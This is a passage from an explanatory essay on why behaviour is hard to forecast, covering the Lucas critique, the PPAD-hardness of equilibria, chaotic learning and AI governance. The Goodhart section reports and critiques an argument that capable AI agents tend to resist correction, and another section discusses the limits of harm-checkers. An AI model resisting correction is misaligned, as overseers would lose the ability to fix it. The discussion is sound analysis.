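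An effect is *identifiable* if the graph and the available data together determine its size. Without a graph, the data give only a range. Of the 500 users with neutral feeds, 100 are polarised. If the other 500 also had neutral feeds, anywhere from none to all of them might be polarised. The total would lie between 100 and 600, so the records alone don't show whether polarisation would rise or fall.

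Researchers usually respond by running an experiment. Gauthier and colleagues assigned feeds on X at random, so users' earlier opinions could not have determined which feed they got. But an experiment has to expose some people to the suspected harm, and it can miss effects that spread between groups of users. Recording opinions before people join costs less and would rule out the second graph, but not a third in which an interest in politics causes both the feed and the opinions.

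### The Lucas critique

Even a well-measured relation may not hold after a policy change, because the new policy can change the expectations that the relation depended on. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 about the models that governments used to compare economic policies. Past records showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government deliberately raised inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms might come to expect the inflation and adjust wages and prices, and unemployment would then go back up.

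The bank's loan applicants show how large the error can be. Suppose natural scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and only people with a natural score of at least 5 repay. Nobody fakes the score while it has no effect on lending, so everyone in the records with a 5 or more repays. The bank therefore sets a cut-off of 5 and forecasts no defaults. But applicants can fake up to two points, so everyone with a natural score of 3 or more now gets a loan, and two in seven borrowers (29 percent) default.

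Lucas's remedy was to model whatever stays fixed when the policy changes. If the bank knows what a loan is worth to applicants and what faking costs, it can work out who will qualify under any cut-off, and it will choose 7. But the value of a loan and the cost of faking can change too. If a business starts selling ready-made credit histories that halve the cost of a point, applicants can afford four extra points, and a cut-off of 7 again leads to a 29 percent default rate.

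The critique is a warning that a relation may fail, but it doesn't establish how often or how badly. A small change may barely affect behaviour. A relation that has held through several policies also deserves more trust than one observed under a single policy.

### Equilibria that are hard to find

Game theory predicts behaviour by finding an equilibrium, but a game may have several. Everyone driving on the left is one equilibrium and everyone driving on the right is another, and the payoffs alone don't show which a country will adopt. A forecaster also needs to know the country's history or conventions.

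Finding even one equilibrium can be hard. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one if players may choose at random, but his proof gives no fast way to find it. In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that the problem is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of search problems based on a puzzle called End of a Line, which *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) defines using two circuits. The puzzle is like a huge building of rooms with one-way doors, where each room has at most one way in and one way out. One circuit gives the next room and the other gives the previous one. You start in a room with a way out but no way in, and have to find another room where a line starts or ends.

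The line you are on must end somewhere. It cannot go on forever, and it cannot loop back, since every room on it has already used its only way in or has none. But if each room's name is 100 bits long, there may be about 10³⁰ rooms, and checking a billion a second would take around 40 trillion years. A fast method for finding Nash equilibria would also solve this puzzle quickly, along with every other problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites a series of results, starting in 2015, that link the difficulty of finding equilibria to assumptions used in cryptography.

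### Did the proofs of autumn 2026 change this?

In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the *exponential-time hypothesis* (ETH), on which researchers had based many hardness results. ETH held that the time required to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain type of logical formula can be true, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that results that relied on ETH have lost their support but may still be true. The theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues, which compares equilibria with End of a Line, never relied on ETH and still holds. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (November 2026) uses the two-player version as an established theorem.

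Estimates of how long it takes to find an approximate equilibrium are more open to challenge, because they rely on a related assumption called ETH for PPAD. According to Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, the new algorithms do not directly contradict this assumption, because its original wording allows for speedups of the size they achieve. A stricter wording without that allowance would be false.

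Another of OpenAI's proofs strengthened the case that approximate equilibria are hard to compute. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, had shown that a well-known slow method for finding them is close to the best possible if two conjectures hold, PCP for PPAD and ETH for PPAD. OpenAI proved the first.

A proof that P = NP would overturn all of this, because it would make every problem in PPAD easy. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that none of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released on 6 October brought us any closer to knowing whether P = NP.

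### What hardness means for a forecaster

Hardness results describe the worst cases as games grow without limit, so they don't show how long a particular game will take to solve. The same is true of their refutations. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow made a similar point about NP-complete problems in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025). Good software now solves or approximates many practical cases, so a proof of hardness is a reason to try other approaches.

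Computers can also quickly solve some large classes of game, including two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But small changes can make these games harder to solve. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) proved that solving them becomes PPAD-complete when each side is a team whose members share a goal but cannot perfectly coordinate.

Settling for an approximate answer is of limited help. For two players with payoffs between 0 and 1, Deng, Li and colleagues report that the best fast method finds choices from which neither player could gain more than about 0.31 by changing their own choice. In the petrol station example, daily profits ranged from £800 to £1,500. If one station charges the high price and the other the low price, the first could gain £200 by switching, which is 0.29 when profits are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because this is below 0.31, the outcome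 would count as an approximate equilibrium, although a sensible forecaster would not expect it to last.

If a powerful computer cannot find a game's equilibrium, the players may not find it either, in which case the equilibrium is a poor forecast of their behaviour.

### Players who never settle

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013), Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer generated two-player games with many moves and random payoffs, and simulated players who gradually came to favour the moves that had given high payoffs. Some games settled on a single outcome, and others had a huge number of stable outcomes. In the rest, play was chaotic and never settled, and payoffs went through quiet periods and then bursts of rapid change, rather like those in financial markets.

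In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly. If they double every round, an error of 0.1 percent in measuring the players' starting tendencies grows to about 100 percent in ten rounds. Forecasting ten more rounds would require measuring those tendencies about a thousand times more precisely.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, proved that, outside some exceptional cases, every game has learning rules that always lead players to an equilibrium. But they conjecture that players could compute such a rule efficiently only if every problem in the class PPAD could be solved efficiently. Piliouras (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, found an obstacle that does not depend on computing power. He describes a simple game in which some of the local equilibria, where small changes bring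 no immediate gain, form a closed loop. For this game, no smooth, deterministic learning rule that stays put at every local equilibrium can reliably draw players to the whole set of them from every starting point. This doesn't rule out learning rules that involve chance, or rules that reach only some of the equilibria.

Averages may still be predictable when individual moves are not. In rock-paper-scissors, players using many common learning rules will cycle endlessly, but in the long run each move comes up about a third of the time. But averages hide swings, so a road's average speed is little help to a commuter who finds it empty one day and jammed the next.

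### Forecasts that people can read

Merton listed public prediction as one of the causes of unanticipated consequences, and the broadcast that kept GPT agents off an empty road is a recent case. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers use the predictions, which moves prices, and the new prices feed into the next predictions.

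A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions to a forecast. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the announced forecast. The bank's forecast of 60 percent defaults was one such forecast. No accurate forecast existed for the navigation app because drivers all changed roads at once.

There may also be more than one accurate forecast. Suppose a regulator announces that a sound bank will probably fail, and it does fail because savers rush to withdraw their money. If the regulator had announced that the bank was safe, it would have survived. Either announcement would have come true, so the regulator can't use accuracy to choose between them. The regulator could keep quiet, but then savers and the bank's managers would lose any warning they could have used.

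### No checker works on every program

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever cause harm. If such a checker existed, it could be used to determine whether any program P finishes or runs forever. A programmer would write a new program that first runs P in isolation, where it can do no damage, and then deletes a hospital's records. The new program causes harm exactly when P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, because a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this argument to superintelligent AI in 2021.

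The proof is sound, but it rules out only a single checker that classifies every possible program without error. An engineer may still be able to show that a particular program is safe or harmful. For example, a program whose first line deletes the hospital's records is easy to classify as harmful.

Developers can also restrict what they build. If a program must finish within an hour, running it for an hour shows whether it does. A recommender that chooses one post for each of 30 types of user makes only 30 decisions, and a person could review them all in an afternoon. Developers can also use a checker that can't classify every program. Running only the programs it approves protects them from the ones it can't classify, but it also means rejecting some harmless ones.

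For AI systems, size is usually a greater obstacle than undecidability. A system that reads 1,000 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs, which is finite but far too many to test. Fortnow notes that programmers generally knew how a well-designed program was meant to work, whereas with neural networks they mostly have to look at inputs and outputs. Someone also has to define harm, and whether code is harmful can depend on the setting in which it is used.

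### Should optimisation have a limit?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, October 2025) argues that nobody can know in advance how far developers can optimise a general-purpose AI system before it starts to work against them. The paper concludes that optimisation needs a principled limit.

Maier and colleagues begin with the gap between an objective and what training produces. A network of limited size cannot represent the ideal behaviour exactly, its training data are an imperfect sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best settings. The objective itself only approximates what the developers want. Maier and colleagues then cite recent theorems on how far a proxy departs from the true goal. Further optimisation keeps helping if very large departures are rarer than very large values of the goal, but if they are common enough, it eventually does harm, sometimes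 without limit. Developers can't tell which case they are in because they can't write down the true goal, and Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default". Finally, they argue that capable agents tend to resist correction whatever their goals are, which could make the damage irreversible.

The starting point is true but weak, because a model that misjudges one image in a million may be adequate even though it does not fully satisfy its objective. Maier and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of probability distributions.

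The step to a "plausible default" is the most doubtful, because not knowing which case applies is no reason to expect the harmful one. Maier and colleagues add that errors can grow in the many directions that the proxy leaves free, but the number of directions alone does not show that the total error will be extreme. Many small, independent errors rarely add up to an extreme total. For that, a few errors must dominate or many must move together. An optimiser may well push them all the same way, but this needs evidence, and Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the two reward models they examined.

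Developers can sometimes forecast the turning point. Gao and colleagues' formula held up well beyond the data they had based it on, although they used an artificial judge in place of people. With real users, developers could regularly ask people to rate samples during training. They would then discover the turning point shortly after passing it, which is good enough if they can go back. The case for a limit therefore depends heavily on irreversibility, and Maier and colleagues cite philosophers who dispute the reasoning behind that step.

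It is also unclear where to set the limit. They suggest stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model, but nobody can measure a margin from an unknown point. Their argument is still a good reason for caution, especially with systems that would be hard to switch off.

### What complexity theory adds

Kolt and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the study of *complex systems*, whose many parts interact in ways that make the whole hard to infer from the parts. They argue that AI systems and their surroundings share several features with ant colonies, cities and financial markets, including sudden changes, feedback loops, and failures that cascade from one network to another. For example, a power cut can take down the internet, which then causes further power cuts.

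Some definite predictions are possible. Suppose ten companies each use an AI system that fails on 1 percent of days. If the failures are independent, all ten systems will fail on the same day about once in 10²⁰ days. If the systems all use the same model and always fail together, this will happen about once in 100 days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the second is much more dangerous for anyone who needs at least one system to work. Kolt and colleagues expect more connected systems to carry more risk and closed ones less, a directional prediction that could be tested.

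Their claim that nobody can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do is harder to assess. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's o3 model, which solved over 25 percent of the difficult mathematics problems in FrontierMath, while earlier models had solved 2 percent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain beyond AI for several years. His forecast was wrong, but that doesn't show that a better one was impossible. They also compare new abilities to water freezing or boiling at a certain temperature. This comparison partly undermines their claim, because anyone who knows the boiling point can predict when water will boil.

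Kolt and colleagues recommend that regulators act early, before they have full information, and keep adjusting the rules. They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which works much better before the disease has spread. The drawback is that regulators will sometimes restrict things that would have been harmless.

### Predicting patterns instead of details

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in the 1960s that sciences of complex phenomena can often predict only the general pattern of events. The theory of evolution explains how species adapt to their surroundings, but biologists cannot use it to forecast which species will exist in a million years. Many of the better-supported predictions about AI agents also describe only a general pattern. For example, Keppo and colleagues could predict that unequal patience would lower the agents' prices, but not what the prices would be.

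A predicted pattern can be enough to act on. A regulator who expects similar pricing programs to keep prices high can start monitoring them without knowing how high prices will be. But a company can't use a pattern to decide how much money to set aside for damages. Hayek also acknowledged that theories that predict only patterns rule out fewer outcomes and are therefore harder to refute. A forecaster who relies on them should say beforehand what would count as a failure.

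### Choosing a plan that works in many scenarios

Someone who can't predict which of several futures will occur can still look for a plan that does reasonably well in most of them. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed this idea into *robust decision making*. Analysts run each plan through many scenarios, find the ones where it does badly, and revise it. They often judge a plan by its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best plan for the same scenario, whereas robust optimisation usually compares plans by their worst outcomes.

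The table applies this to the video site, using the trust model's long-run weekly clicks. It assumes that a feed with a quarter as much clickbait gets a quarter of the extra clicks and destroys trust a quarter as fast.

| Trust lost each week if all titles are clickbait | Honest feed | A quarter clickbait | All clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 114 | 143 |
| 4% | 100 | 104 | 111 |
| 10% | 100 | 83 | 67 |
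| 15% | 100 | 71 | 50 |
| **Largest regret** | 43 | 29 | 50 |

The mixed feed has the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the best choice in any scenario. A company that chooses it gives up some clicks in every scenario but avoids a large mistake.

The answer also depends on which scenarios the analysts include. If they add one where trust falls by 40 percent a week, the mixed feed gets 42 clicks, its largest regret rises to 58, and the honest feed becomes the better choice. They would also need to measure viewers' satisfaction separately, because a plan can be robust in clicks and still be bad for viewers in every scenario.

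### Releasing a system in stages

A company can also release a system to a few people, measure what happens, and expand only if the results are good. Choosing the measurements in advance stops the company from picking whichever ones look best afterwards. This doesn't require a complete model, and it may catch effects that nobody predicted, if they affect something the company measures.

Small trials take time, put the first users at risk, and miss rare harms. If none of 10,000 users comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, 30,000 of 100 million users would be seriously harmed.

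Other harms appear only at scale. In the road network with 18 drivers, each driver's trip cost 300 before the city built the link. In a pilot that lets only two drivers use the link, their trips cost 200 and everyone else's cost 310. The average falls to 298, so the pilot looks like a modest success. The average rises above 300 only when more than a third of drivers use the link, and when all 18 do, every trip costs 360. The city would need a model of congestion as well as the pilot to anticipate this.

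The company must also decide what result would make it stop the release. Kolt and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act lets officials revise its list of high-risk systems, but that it is unclear what information would lead them to do so. They think some vagueness is reasonable, since detailed rules can't cover every contingency. But vague rules also make it easier to explain away bad news. Fixed triggers can instead cause false alarms. If a company tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 percent chance of at least one. Stricter triggers would cause fewer false alarms, but a real harm would have to grow larger before anyone stopped the release.
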